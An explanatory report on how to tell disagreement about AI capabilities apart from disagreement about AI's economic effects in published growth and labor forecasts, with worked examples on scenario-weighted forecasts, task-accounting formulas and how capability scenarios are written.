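# How to separate disagreement about AI capabilities from disagreement about AI's economic effects

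## The two questions inside a forecast of AI's economic effects

A forecast of the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of how much AI will change output, productivity, employment or a similar quantity over a stated number of years. Economists, banks, international organisations and AI researchers have published many such estimates since 2023, and they vary widely. The economist Tom Cunningham tabulated fourteen of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). The amount AI is forecast to add to annual growth ranges from 0.07 percentage points, in a paper by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, to about 30 points, in a model from the research organisation Epoch AI.

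Government and private forecasters typically expect the US economy to grow by about 2 percent a year over the medium run. At that rate, it would be 22 percent larger after ten years. Adding Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to annual growth would make it 23 percent larger, while adding Epoch AI's 30 points would make it sixteen times its original size. Acemoglu's number is for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined and the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth, while Epoch AI's is for the growth of world output. That difference is far too small to explain the gap between the two forecasts.

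Each of these numbers rests on two beliefs. The first is about *capability*, meaning what AI systems can do at a stated cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The second is about *economic mechanisms*, the processes that turn capability into economic outcomes, such as adoption, bottlenecks, investment, faster research or the creation of new jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) call such predictions "joint forecasts" for this reason in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI specialists, proven forecasters and the general public. The model behind the highest figure, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), combines a model of AI development, driven by computing power, with a model of automation and economic growth to produce a single growth rate.

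People who read only the final number can easily confuse beliefs about AI's capabilities with beliefs about its economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, gives the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both may be right, even though they seem to disagree, because the researcher is predicting when AI will reach a certain capability and the economist is predicting when it will have a major effect on labor.

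### The weighted average

To pull the two beliefs apart, a researcher writes a set of *capability scenarios*. A capability scenario is a description of what AI can do by a given date, which forecasters then suppose to be true. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, for instance, AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Each forecaster gives every scenario a probability, and also makes a *conditional forecast* for each: the growth rate, say, that they would expect if that scenario came true. An *unconditional forecast* takes everything into account, including the forecaster's doubt about how capable AI will become. If the scenarios do not overlap and between them cover every possibility, simple arithmetic ties the three quantities together:

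unconditional forecast = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × conditional forecast for it)

An example with three invented forecasters shows what an overall forecast can conceal. Each forecasts yearly economic growth under two scenarios, rapid AI progress and anything slower.

| Forecaster | Probability of rapid progress | Growth with it | Growth without it | Unconditional forecast |
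|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4% | 2% | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3% |
| B | 10% | 12% | 2% | 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3% |
| C | 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7% |

A and C both give rapid progress a one-half chance and differ only in the growth they expect if it happens. That difference is 8 points, so their totals differ by 4 points. This is *mechanism disagreement*, a difference between people's forecasts for the same capability scenario. B and C have identical conditional forecasts and differ only in the probability they give rapid progress, which is *capability disagreement*. Their probabilities differ by 40 percentage points, and both think rapid progress would add 10 points of growth, so their totals also differ by 4 points. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell that the two gaps had different causes.

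The disagreement between A and B is harder to divide. Both expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress, but they disagree about capability and about mechanisms. A thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and would have fairly mild effects, whereas B thinks it is improbable but would have enormous effects. These disagreements cancel out, so both forecast 3 percent growth. The size of each disagreement depends on which estimate is changed first. If A adopts B's probability first, A's forecast falls by 0.8 points, and adopting B's growth figure then raises it by 0.8. In the opposite order, the forecast rises by 4 points and then falls by 4. So the share of a dispute that is about capability is undefined until someone chooses a rule for dividing it.

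Now suppose the date arrives and everyone can see whether rapid progress happened. If it did not, all three expect 2 percent, so they agree. If it did, A expects 4 percent, while B and C expect 12. B and C now agree, the gap between A and C has doubled to 8 points, and A and B, who had seemed to agree, are also 8 points apart.

The formula holds exactly for averages (expected values) but not necessarily for medians, which surveys often collect. B gives a 90 percent chance to a world with 2 percent growth, so B's median forecast is 2 percent although B's average is 3. A person's average forecasts are *coherent* if the unconditional forecast equals the probability-weighted average of the conditional ones. If B announced an unconditional average of 5 percent, at least one of B's numbers would have to be wrong.

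Forecasters are also unsure of their own answers, which is separate from how much they disagree with one another. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. Economists typically gave a 10 percent chance that growth would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent. A spread like that is *within-forecaster uncertainty*. Two economists who gave the same range would agree completely, even though each was very unsure.

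The formula works equally well for the *labor force participation rate*, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a plain-language summary of the same survey, gives the US rate as 62.6 percent in 2025 and the economists' median forecast for 2050 under the rapid scenario as 55 percent. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes a single projection with no AI scenarios, projects about 62.2 percent for 2050. The gap between 55 and 62.2 is not by itself evidence of a disagreement, because the lower figure assumes the rapid scenario, which the economists gave a 14 percent chance on average.

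### Where adoption belongs

Adoption, meaning the actual use of AI by firms and households, can be counted as part of either AI's capabilities or its economic effects, and writers have classified it differently. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts views on the future of work by two questions. The first, when AI will reliably complete many work tasks, combines capability with diffusion. The second is how strongly AI will create new jobs. This is a reasonable way to sort opinions about employment, but it groups people who think the technology is twenty years off with people who think it is nearly here and that firms will take twenty years to use it. Sarma and colleagues treat deployment as a separate stage, between the first existence of a capability and its effects on society.

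It is hard to tell from economic data how much AI can do, because its effect on output also depends on how widely people use it. The model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, has one parameter for the share of tasks that AI can affect and another for how widely people use it on those tasks, and it always multiplies the two together. If AI can affect 40 percent of work and people use it on 30 percent of that, AI is involved in 12 percent of all work. Swapping the two numbers gives the same 12 percent and the same effect on output, so no amount of output data could distinguish the two cases.

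Karger and colleagues treat adoption as separate from capabilities. They told their respondents that the scenarios described capabilities only, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating new systems might delay their use. This report also counts adoption as an economic mechanism, mainly because an evaluator can test whether a system does a job before anyone buys it, whereas its use depends on managers, regulators and customers.

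This distinction works only if the definition of capability includes cost and reliability. Karger and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the task as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. Without a condition like this, a firm that rejected an expensive and error-prone system would look like a slow adopter, even though the obstacle was the system's limitations.

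Even when the two questions are carefully separated, the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that very capable systems might remove obstacles to their own deployment by adapting to a firm's ways of working or learning on the job. This fits the scheme, since a forecaster who believes it will give a higher conditional forecast for the scenario with very capable systems. The influence of economics on capabilities is more of a problem. Investment in computing power depends on economic conditions, and in Epoch AI's model it also drives AI progress, so a forecaster who changes their mind about the economics may have to change their scenario probabilities too. The weighted average is still correct in that case, but the scenario probabilities and the conditional forecasts are not independent.

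### Different evidence and different policies

The two questions are worth separating because they have different answers, and different people study them. Karger and colleagues name two research fields that deal mainly with capability: benchmarking, in which computer scientists devise tasks to find the limits of AI systems, and the collection of forecasts about what those systems will do next. Economists study what capable AI does once it exists, using adoption surveys, productivity statistics and employment records. A better benchmark score is relevant to the dispute between B and C, but it does little to resolve the one between A and C, who already agree about the benchmarks.

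Sarma and colleagues organise the experts' disputes around *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. Their capability crux is whether larger versions of existing kinds of AI system will be enough to reach AGI. As evidence, they would look at how models from training runs costing $10 billion or more handle entirely new kinds of task. Their diffusion crux is how fast AGI-level systems would transform the economy, and they are less hopeful about settling it gradually. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which suggests that barriers to adoption are low. Danish labor-market records showed hardly any effect through early 2024, which is consistent with high barriers but also with the early stages of a technology that later transforms the economy.

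Another weakness of economic data is that they depend on both what AI can do and how those capabilities affect the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) proposes to find out which jobs AI can automate by watching wages. Under this approach, if copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, AI can do the easy tasks but not the hard ones. But nurses' pay would also hold up if AI could do much of their work and hospitals were not yet allowed to use it. Korinek and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the whole economy. They point out that AI's fairly muted effects on the labor market so far are consistent with both a future in which the effects stay small and one in which an upheaval has only just begun. Direct tests of AI systems are the way to resolve the part of this ambiguity that concerns capabilities.

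The policies differ as well. In their review of earlier work, Karger and colleagues suggest that help aimed at particular workers may be the best response if AI spreads slowly and unevenly, while fast and broad automation may call for changes to taxation and redistribution on a scale without peacetime precedent. AI Frontiers warns that a government that borrows against growth that never comes risks a debt crisis, while one that plans for modest change but gets explosive growth may face mass displacement with an unemployment system that wasn't designed for it.

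A single growth figure is poor guidance for a government. A and B both forecast 3 percent, but a finance ministry that believed A could plan for growth between 2 and 4 percent and would have little need for emergency measures. If it believed B, it should budget for 2 percent and prepare a contingency plan for 12 percent. It would also want to follow tests of AI systems closely, because it would learn from the results when to use that plan. Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between types of policy. Safety and security measures should respond to AI capabilities, since a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used, while labor and education policy can respond to the economic changes themselves, which leave more time to react.

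### Narrowing a dispute and clarifying it

Separating the questions might *narrow* a dispute, so that people's forecasts move closer together, or it might only *clarify* the dispute, so that they can say where they differ.

If B studies recent test results and raises the probability of rapid progress from 10 to 30 percent, B's total rises from 3 to 5 percent, which narrows the disagreement with C by half. If A and C compare their tables and find that they disagree only about whether rapid progress would bring 4 percent growth or 12, they have clarified their disagreement. Their forecasts stay the same, but they now know what to argue about and which evidence to look for. If A and B did the same, they would discover a disagreement they did not know they had. Clarifying can therefore make people look further apart, but that does not mean it has failed.

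Narrowing disagreement isn't always a good sign either, since people can converge out of politeness or because they share an error. Sarma and colleagues write that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus", because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. That seems right for someone planning for several possible futures, but a budget office that has to put one growth rate in its projections still has a use for forecasts that agree.

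Researchers give two rival accounts of where the disagreement about AI and growth mainly lies. According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham thinks forecasters largely share the same economic logic but disagree about whether transformative capabilities will arrive. Karger and colleagues concluded from their survey that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will come.

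## Reading the assumptions out of published forecasts

Most published forecasts of AI's economic effects do not include scenario probabilities or conditional forecasts, but readers can still find the numbers used in the calculation and infer the forecaster's beliefs from them. This is easiest when the forecast comes from multiplying a few numbers. The economists Haskel and Corrado reviewed studies that estimated AI would add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. They found that most used the same method, task accounting, which multiplies the estimated share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the estimated savings on that work.

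### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year is the best-known example. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up improvements in different parts of an economy. If tasks that make up 10 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper to do, the rule puts the gain in total factor productivity at about 2 percent. It is an approximation that works for fairly small changes. For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

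TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate × labor cost saving on them × labor's share of costs

A task is exposed if AI could greatly shorten the time it takes. Acemoglu used an estimate that large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could do this for about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their contribution to GDP. For the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years he used 23 percent, a figure that Svanberg and colleagues had calculated for computer vision. Together these two numbers mean that AI affects 4.6 percent of all work. The saving on that work, 27 percent, is an average from studies of workers who had AI assistants. Since AI saves only labor costs in this calculation, and labor accounts for 57 percent of the total, the last step is to multiply by 0.57:

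0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071, or 0.71 percent over the decade

Acemoglu treats this estimate as an upper limit because the early studies covered easy-to-learn tasks, where it is fairly clear what to do and easy to measure success. He expects AI to help less with hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, and accounting for them lowers his estimate to below 0.53 percent.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used different numbers in the same formula and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much. They call this their median estimate, but it comes from one baseline scenario, and their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points. They set exposure at 60 percent, based on a study of the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they involve. They rejected the 23 percent figure because it covers only computer vision and reflects what AI cost at the time of the study, so using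 it for a whole decade would mean assuming that AI will not get cheaper. They replaced it with 50 percent, their estimate of the share after ten years if computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, about the recent rate. They raised the labor cost saving to 40 percent and kept Acemoglu's 57 percent for labor's share.

Because the two forecasts share a formula, each input's contribution to the gap between them can be calculated. As with forecasters A and B, the answer depends on the order in which the inputs are changed, one at a time. Adopting the 60 percent exposure figure would raise Acemoglu's forecast by 0.14 points a year if he changed that input first, but by 0.46 points if he changed it last, after the other two. Exposure would account for either 23 or 74 percent of the 0.61-point gap.

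Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. If you divide Aghion and Bunel's number for each input by Acemoglu's and take the logarithm of each result, the logarithms add up exactly to the logarithm of the overall ratio, whatever the order.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 48% |
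| Exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.17 | 0.78 | 34% |
| Labor cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.48 | 0.39 | 17% |
| Labor's share of costs | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.71% | 6.84% | 9.66 | 2.27 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding.)

This is one possible rule for dividing a gap. It compares proportions, so a tripling from 1 to 3 percent counts as much as a tripling from 20 to 60 percent. It works only when both forecasts multiply the same inputs, so it cannot divide the gap between Acemoglu and Epoch AI, because Epoch AI's model has a different structure. It also does not work for the weighted average of scenarios, which is a sum.

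### Which inputs are about AI

Exposure is a measure of capability, and labor's share of costs is an economic input. The other two inputs combine capability and economics. Whether it pays to automate a task depends on the cost of the AI system, which is part of its capability, and on wages and the cost of reorganising the work. The size of the saving depends on how good the system is and how well people use it. By this classification, 48 percent of the gap comes from capability, 52 percent from mixed inputs, and none from purely economic ones.

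Aghion and Bunel raised the figure from 23 to 50 percent only because they expect computing to get cheaper. That is a belief about the cost of AI, so this part of the gap counts as disagreement about capability, even though the input mixes capability and economics. Including it brings capability's share of the gap to about 83 percent.

The remaining 17 percent, from the labor cost saving, comes from how the two sides read three studies of tools that already existed, and has little to do with anyone's view of the future. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of a 40 percent gain among professionals doing writing tasks and a 14 percent gain among customer service staff. The customer service figure comes from the first month after the staff got their AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel used the 25 percent gain reached some months later, which alone would raise the average to 32.5 percent. They also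 included a study in which programmers gained 56 percent. They say Acemoglu left it out because its task was too narrow.

Similarly, the estimates of exposure, the largest part of the gap, are 20 and 60 percent because they measure exposure differently, not because they rest on different predictions of what AI will be able to do in 2034. A third study, which also went task by task, got 18.5 percent for advanced economies. Acemoglu and Aghion could agree about the AI systems of the next decade and still differ by a factor of three on this input. The logarithms divide the difference between the numbers exactly, but part of that difference comes from how exposure is measured, so the 83 percent overstates how much the two economists disagree about AI itself.

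An input's name can also be misleading. Cunningham lists the main assumptions behind twelve of the forecasts he collected, including an International Monetary Fund study of Europe by Misch and colleagues. They represent regulation by lowering AI exposure. If exposure were half as large in the tasks, occupations and sectors that regulation affects, Europe's productivity gains would fall by over 30 percent. Exposure is the input that looks most like a measure of capability, but in this model it also reflects regulation, which is an economic mechanism.

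His notes also show how often forecasters borrow from each other. The 23 percent figure for computer vision appears in Acemoglu's forecast, in the IMF study and in a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year, a number they took partly from Goldman Sachs. Agreement among forecasts like these is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistake in the original figure would affect all of them.

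Some forecasts have no separate inputs for AI's capabilities and its economic effects. Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by historical comparison. European productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and US growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with the spread of digital technology from the mid-1990s. If AI resembles one of these, it will add 1.3 or 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Someone who thinks 1.3 is too high might believe that AI is a lesser technology than electricity, or that modern economies are slower to reorganise, but the comparison combines both factors in a single number.

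### Cunningham's conclusion

Acemoglu's and Aghion's forecasts are both on the low side of the wider debate. According to Cunningham, most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expect between 3 and 30. He concludes that the two groups disagree about the AI rather than the economics. His evidence is that the economists' models hold AI at its present ability and leave out the possibility that it will speed up innovation. Cunningham put this more bluntly a month earlier in his post *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), writing that the forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel "both effectively assume that AI will not get any better".

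This description is fair for Acemoglu's calculation but only partly right for Aghion and Bunel's, because they allow AI to get cheaper. If they had kept the 23 percent figure, their forecast would have been 0.31 points a year instead of 0.68, so more than half of it depends on falling costs. They hold fixed how many tasks AI can help with and how much it helps. The Penn Wharton forecast also allows for some improvement, with labor cost savings growing from about 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. Still, none of these economists modeled anything like the AI systems the insiders have in mind.

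The omission of innovation is weaker support for his conclusion. Innovation is an economic mechanism, but a forecaster might leave it out because they doubt that AI can do research, which is a belief about capability. Or they might believe that good ideas are getting harder to find, so that even a large increase in research would add little to growth. Aghion and Bunel instead left it out because they found the size of the effect too hard to estimate, though they wrote that AI could automate the production of ideas and raise growth permanently. Their 0.68 is therefore weak evidence of what they expect from AI in total, and they note that it may be a lower bound for this reason. They also name a factor that could work in the opposite direction, the lack of competition among the firms that supply data and computing power.

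Two forecasts by the economist Anton Korinek give Cunningham some support. In 2023 Korinek, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson assumed that generative AI would make people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive and that such work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives an 18 percent gain over ten years. They added one percentage point a year for faster innovation, and Cunningham lists the total as 2.8 points a year. A year later Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the arrival of AGI, with machines able to do all work within 20 years, and growth rose to about 18 percent a year. Korinek was considering much more capable AI the second time, and presumably had not changed his mind about how economies work. But he also used a different model, so the jump is not due to capability alone.

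### Forecasts that nobody has published

Economists assumed weak AI, but Cunningham's conclusion also requires that they would forecast something like the insiders' growth rates if they assumed strong AI. Their forecasts for weak AI don't show whether they would. Two economists could use identical inputs and both publish Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07, yet disagree about the effects of strong AI. One might think that AI able to do nearly all work would bring 20 percent growth a year, while the other might expect 3 percent because people would still have to build the power stations, run the clinical trials and approve the permits.

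Few published forecasts could settle this. Nearly all the forecasts of high growth are based on very capable AI, and most forecasts of low growth are based on AI close to what exists now, so assumed capability and predicted growth rise together. This pattern would appear if everybody shared one view of how AI affects the economy, but also if economists were sceptical about both AI's capabilities and its economic effects. We would need to find people who expect very capable AI but only ordinary growth to tell these explanations apart. Cunningham names two such people as exceptions to his conclusion: the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI.

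| | Ordinary or slightly faster growth | Very fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI close to its present ability | Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | Nobody in the collection |
| Very capable AI | Cowen; Karpathy | Korinek and Suh; Epoch AI |

These two people matter more than their number suggests, because the economists in the top row have not said where they would be in the bottom row. Assuming they agree with the insiders about economics is therefore a guess. Karger and colleagues did ask, and they reached the opposite conclusion from Cunningham.

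The formula's structure is another reason for doubt. If an economist believed that AI would do every task in the economy within ten years and reduce labor costs to zero, the first three inputs would all be 1, and the formula would give a gain of 57 percent over the decade, or less than 6 points a year. The approximation is poor for changes this large. An exact calculation, with costs falling by 57 percent, gives an economy that produces 2.3 times as much from the same resources, which is still less than 9 percent growth a year. The formula cannot produce 30 percent annual growth under any assumptions about AI. To reach that rate, a model must include a process that builds on itself, such as investing output in machines that produce more output.

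The choice of formula also reflects a belief, but it is hard to tell whether that belief is about AI's capabilities or its economic effects. An economist who expects modest AI has good reason to use a formula for small changes, and would presumably use a different one for AGI. Another economist might use the same formula because they doubt that AI could ever make growth self-reinforcing.

High forecasts need the same care. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is conditional on their baseline AGI scenario, and the same paper has a scenario in which AI never automates everything. Comparing the 18 percent directly with Acemoglu's number exaggerates how much they disagree. Cunningham also quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch AI model behind the 30 percent figure, who does not personally predict growth that fast in the US over the next ten years.

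*Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Acemoglu said in April 2026 that widespread automation would not happen in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Automation requires both a system that can do the work and a firm that uses it. Acemoglu may doubt either, and his prediction does not show which. It also does not show what he thinks would follow if widespread automation did happen in that time.

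Forecasting sites and financial markets have the same limitation. In October 2025 the typical forecaster on Metaculus, a prediction site, expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic statistics. This seems to fit Cowen and Karpathy's position, but Cunningham points out that a smooth forecast could also come from people who expect dramatic effects but are unsure when the technology will arrive, or from people who disagree with one another. He also cites an argument that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. Rates had not risen, which could mean that investors doubted the technology, or that they believed in it but expected little to change.

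### Disputes about the economics

Anton Shenk, writing for AI Frontiers, covers much the same debate but attributes more of it to economics. He traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions: which tasks AI can automate, how far institutions slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation. He calls the result "a disagreement about mechanisms", but his list mixes assumptions about capabilities with assumptions about economics.

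Which tasks AI can automate is a question about capability. Shenk contrasts Acemoglu, who sees a lasting divide between easy and hard tasks, with Korinek, who sees a continuous range of difficulty that AI will move up as developers add computing power and data. Shenk and Cunningham agree on this point but use different words for it. Institutional friction is a question about mechanism, and innovation involves both capability and mechanism. Innovation depends partly on whether AI can form hypotheses and design experiments, but growth accelerates only if the number of AI researchers rises fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

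Shenk uses the gap between the Goldman Sachs and Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) forecasts as an example of a dispute about friction. Goldman Sachs forecasts an extra 1.5 points a year, and the OECD forecasts about 0.5. He writes that both think AI does useful work but disagree about whether the economy can absorb it. In health care, for instance, a system that reads scans well still has to get through device approval, liability law and insurance rules.

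The inputs suggest that this example is weaker than it looks. Goldman's figure of 1.5 points is for labor productivity, while the OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) puts the gain in TFP at 0.25 to 0.6 points. The OECD range for labor productivity is 0.4 to 0.9 points, so using the same measure closes a good part of the gap. The forecasts also cover different periods. Goldman's applies to the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, and its economists note that productivity booms have historically begun about 20 years after a breakthrough. The OECD's covers the decade from early 2024, when fewer than 5 percent of US firms used AI. The two teams could agree on how slowly firms adopt new technology and still publish these numbers.

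The debate about jobs offers clearer examples of mechanism disagreement. Tawil sorts the main views into three camps. The *alarmed* expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. The *patient* expect the change to take several decades or longer. The *excited* think AI will create more opportunities for human work than it eliminates.

The alarmed and some of the excited agree about the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he doubts that new jobs would fully make up for the losses. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Tawil counts among the excited, expects an economic boom with record job and wage growth. Tawil says the technology executives and investors in this group believe that AI will soon be highly capable. They differ from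 the alarmed over how the money AI saves will be spent, which better tests of AI systems would not settle. If firms spend it on more automation, demand for labor keeps falling, but if households spend it on construction, hospitality and personal services, people find work there.

This does not directly contradict Cunningham, because he was writing about growth. Amodei and Andreessen could both forecast an economic boom and still disagree about employment. Outcomes can also diverge within a single model. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, output soars and everyone keeps a job, but wages fall by about 85 percent. How much of a disagreement comes from views about capabilities, and how much from views about economic mechanisms, can therefore depend on the outcome being forecast, even among the same people.

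People who are alarmed about AI and people who expect slow change disagree partly about AI's capabilities and partly about its economic effects. The second group gives three reasons for its view: AI systems fail at long and complex tasks, they make too many errors for people to trust them, and firms need years to reorganise. The first two are limits on capability, while the third concerns how capabilities lead to economic effects.

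New test results can change one part of this position without changing the rest. To illustrate the first limitation, Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 4.17 percent in March 2026. If a later system reached 40 percent, someone in the patient camp could expect capable AI much sooner and still think that firms would take decades to adopt it. Factories took more than forty years to redesign their floors around electricity, even though the motors already worked.

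## Writing capability scenarios that experts read the same way

Researchers can ask economists to forecast the effects of much stronger AI, conditional on a scenario that describes what it can do. This works only if respondents imagine roughly the same thing when they read the scenario. If one economist pictures a system that drafts reports and another pictures one that runs companies, their forecasts will differ even if they agree about economics. Researchers would then mistake a difference about capability for disagreement about AI's economic effects.

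Karger and colleagues used three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each is a few paragraphs of concrete examples, and the table below lists the main examples.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts, without revolutionary inventions | AI researchers do years of work in months or even days |
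| Freelance software | AI can do about half the jobs that take an expert 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Writing | Decent short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers would accept with ordinary editing | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker Prize quality |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people and without help | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |
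| Cars | None can drive itself everywhere | Robo-taxis go wherever a human driver can | Robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |

### The date

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but respondents forecast the economy for the start of 2030 and the start of 2050, and neither date fits the scenarios well. The earlier growth forecast covers the five years up to the start of 2030, so it ends almost a year before the AI in the scenario has to exist. One economist might assume that most of the progress happens late, with hardly any effect on growth before 2030, while another assumes steady progress throughout.

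The 2050 forecast has the opposite problem, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists could both assume slow progress until then, but one might expect AI to surpass people by 2040 and the other might expect it never to. Their 2050 growth forecasts for the slow scenario would then differ because of their views on capability.

A near date still has advantages. People can judge the AI of 2030 from present trends, and they will soon find out whether they were right. Few could picture the AI of 2050 in as much detail. A survey could instead leave out the date and ask how fast the economy would grow in the ten years after a capability first exists. That would remove the timing problem, but the answers would be hard to compare with official projections for particular years.

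The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and proven forecasters. One round specified a level of capability and asked when AI would reach it. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Asking for a date is a good way to measure beliefs about capability, but it does not produce a forecast of economic effects.

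### Thinking and robotics

The three scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (carrying out long tasks independently) and robotics. Scenarios for the whole economy need to include robotics because much work is physical, but combining all five abilities in one description forces them to advance together. An economist who expected superb software and clumsy robots had no scenario that fit, and was told to choose the closest match overall.

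Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could therefore imagine different mixes of abilities under the same label. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. That suggests respondents read the scenarios alike. It also means that some of the forecasts for rapid progress assume weaker robots than the text describes, which may partly explain why they are so moderate.

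When respondents amend a scenario in their written explanations, it suggests that the scenario combines too much. The simplest remedy is to vary thinking and robotics separately, which would give four scenarios with two levels of each. Leaving robots out makes a scenario shorter, and the institute's definition of AGI does this by covering only "primarily non-physical" occupations. But each economist then has to guess what robots can do, and the survey does not record the guess.

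Separate questions can recover part of the missing information. Respondents to the economic survey also gave the probability that, by the end of 2030, people could buy a household robot that does at least four of five chores as well as a typical person, succeeding more than 99 percent of the time. The chores involved the dishwasher, laundry, groceries, basic meals and vacuuming. Researchers could compare the growth forecasts of respondents who expect such a robot with the forecasts of those who don't.

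### Capability, use and economic results

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from technology to economy into three stages:

- *Capability existence* begins when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment* begins when people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working.
- *Societal transformation* begins when AI has measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics.

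A scenario meant to isolate capability should describe only what AI can do. Karger and colleagues therefore told respondents to set adoption aside when judging which scenario would come true, so that they could ask about adoption as an outcome. The median economist expected workers to use generative AI during 8 percent of their work hours in 2030 under slow progress and 24 percent under rapid progress. If the scenarios had fixed these numbers in advance, the survey could not have measured what economists believe about adoption.

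Scenarios could instead describe how AI is used, because statisticians can count users, whereas a company may keep a new ability secret. Sarma and colleagues also warn that laboratory tests may fail to establish the broad abilities that matter most. They consider defining levels of AI by the computing power used to train it, which is easier to observe, but reject this as a main definition because the same amount of computing can produce systems of different ability.

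A worse mistake is to write economic results into the scenario. The most extreme scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), called Take-Off, combines very capable AI with substantial economic growth and widespread job losses. This is useful to a ministry rehearsing its response, but an economist asked to forecast growth in that world has already been told part of the answer. Some definitions of "transformative AI" have the same defect because they require growth to accelerate tenfold.

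A scenario goes beyond capabilities if it contains a sentence that an economist could dispute without disputing what AI can do. Even the scenarios of Karger and colleagues contain a few such sentences. In the slow scenario, writers enjoy "a small productivity boost", which is an economic effect. In the moderate one, people still run the boardrooms, which is a claim about how AI is used.

The causes given for a capability scenario can also bring in economic assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an OECD scenario in which AI progress stalls, and one possible cause is a large drop in AI investment. Such a drop could slow the economy whatever AI can do, so two economists who imagined different causes for the stall would give different growth forecasts.

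### Cost and reliability

In the economic survey, AI has a capability only if the computing costs no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same working time. The AI must also usually be at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard for AGI allowed the system to cost up to five times as much as human labor, but required it to outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every occupation it covers.

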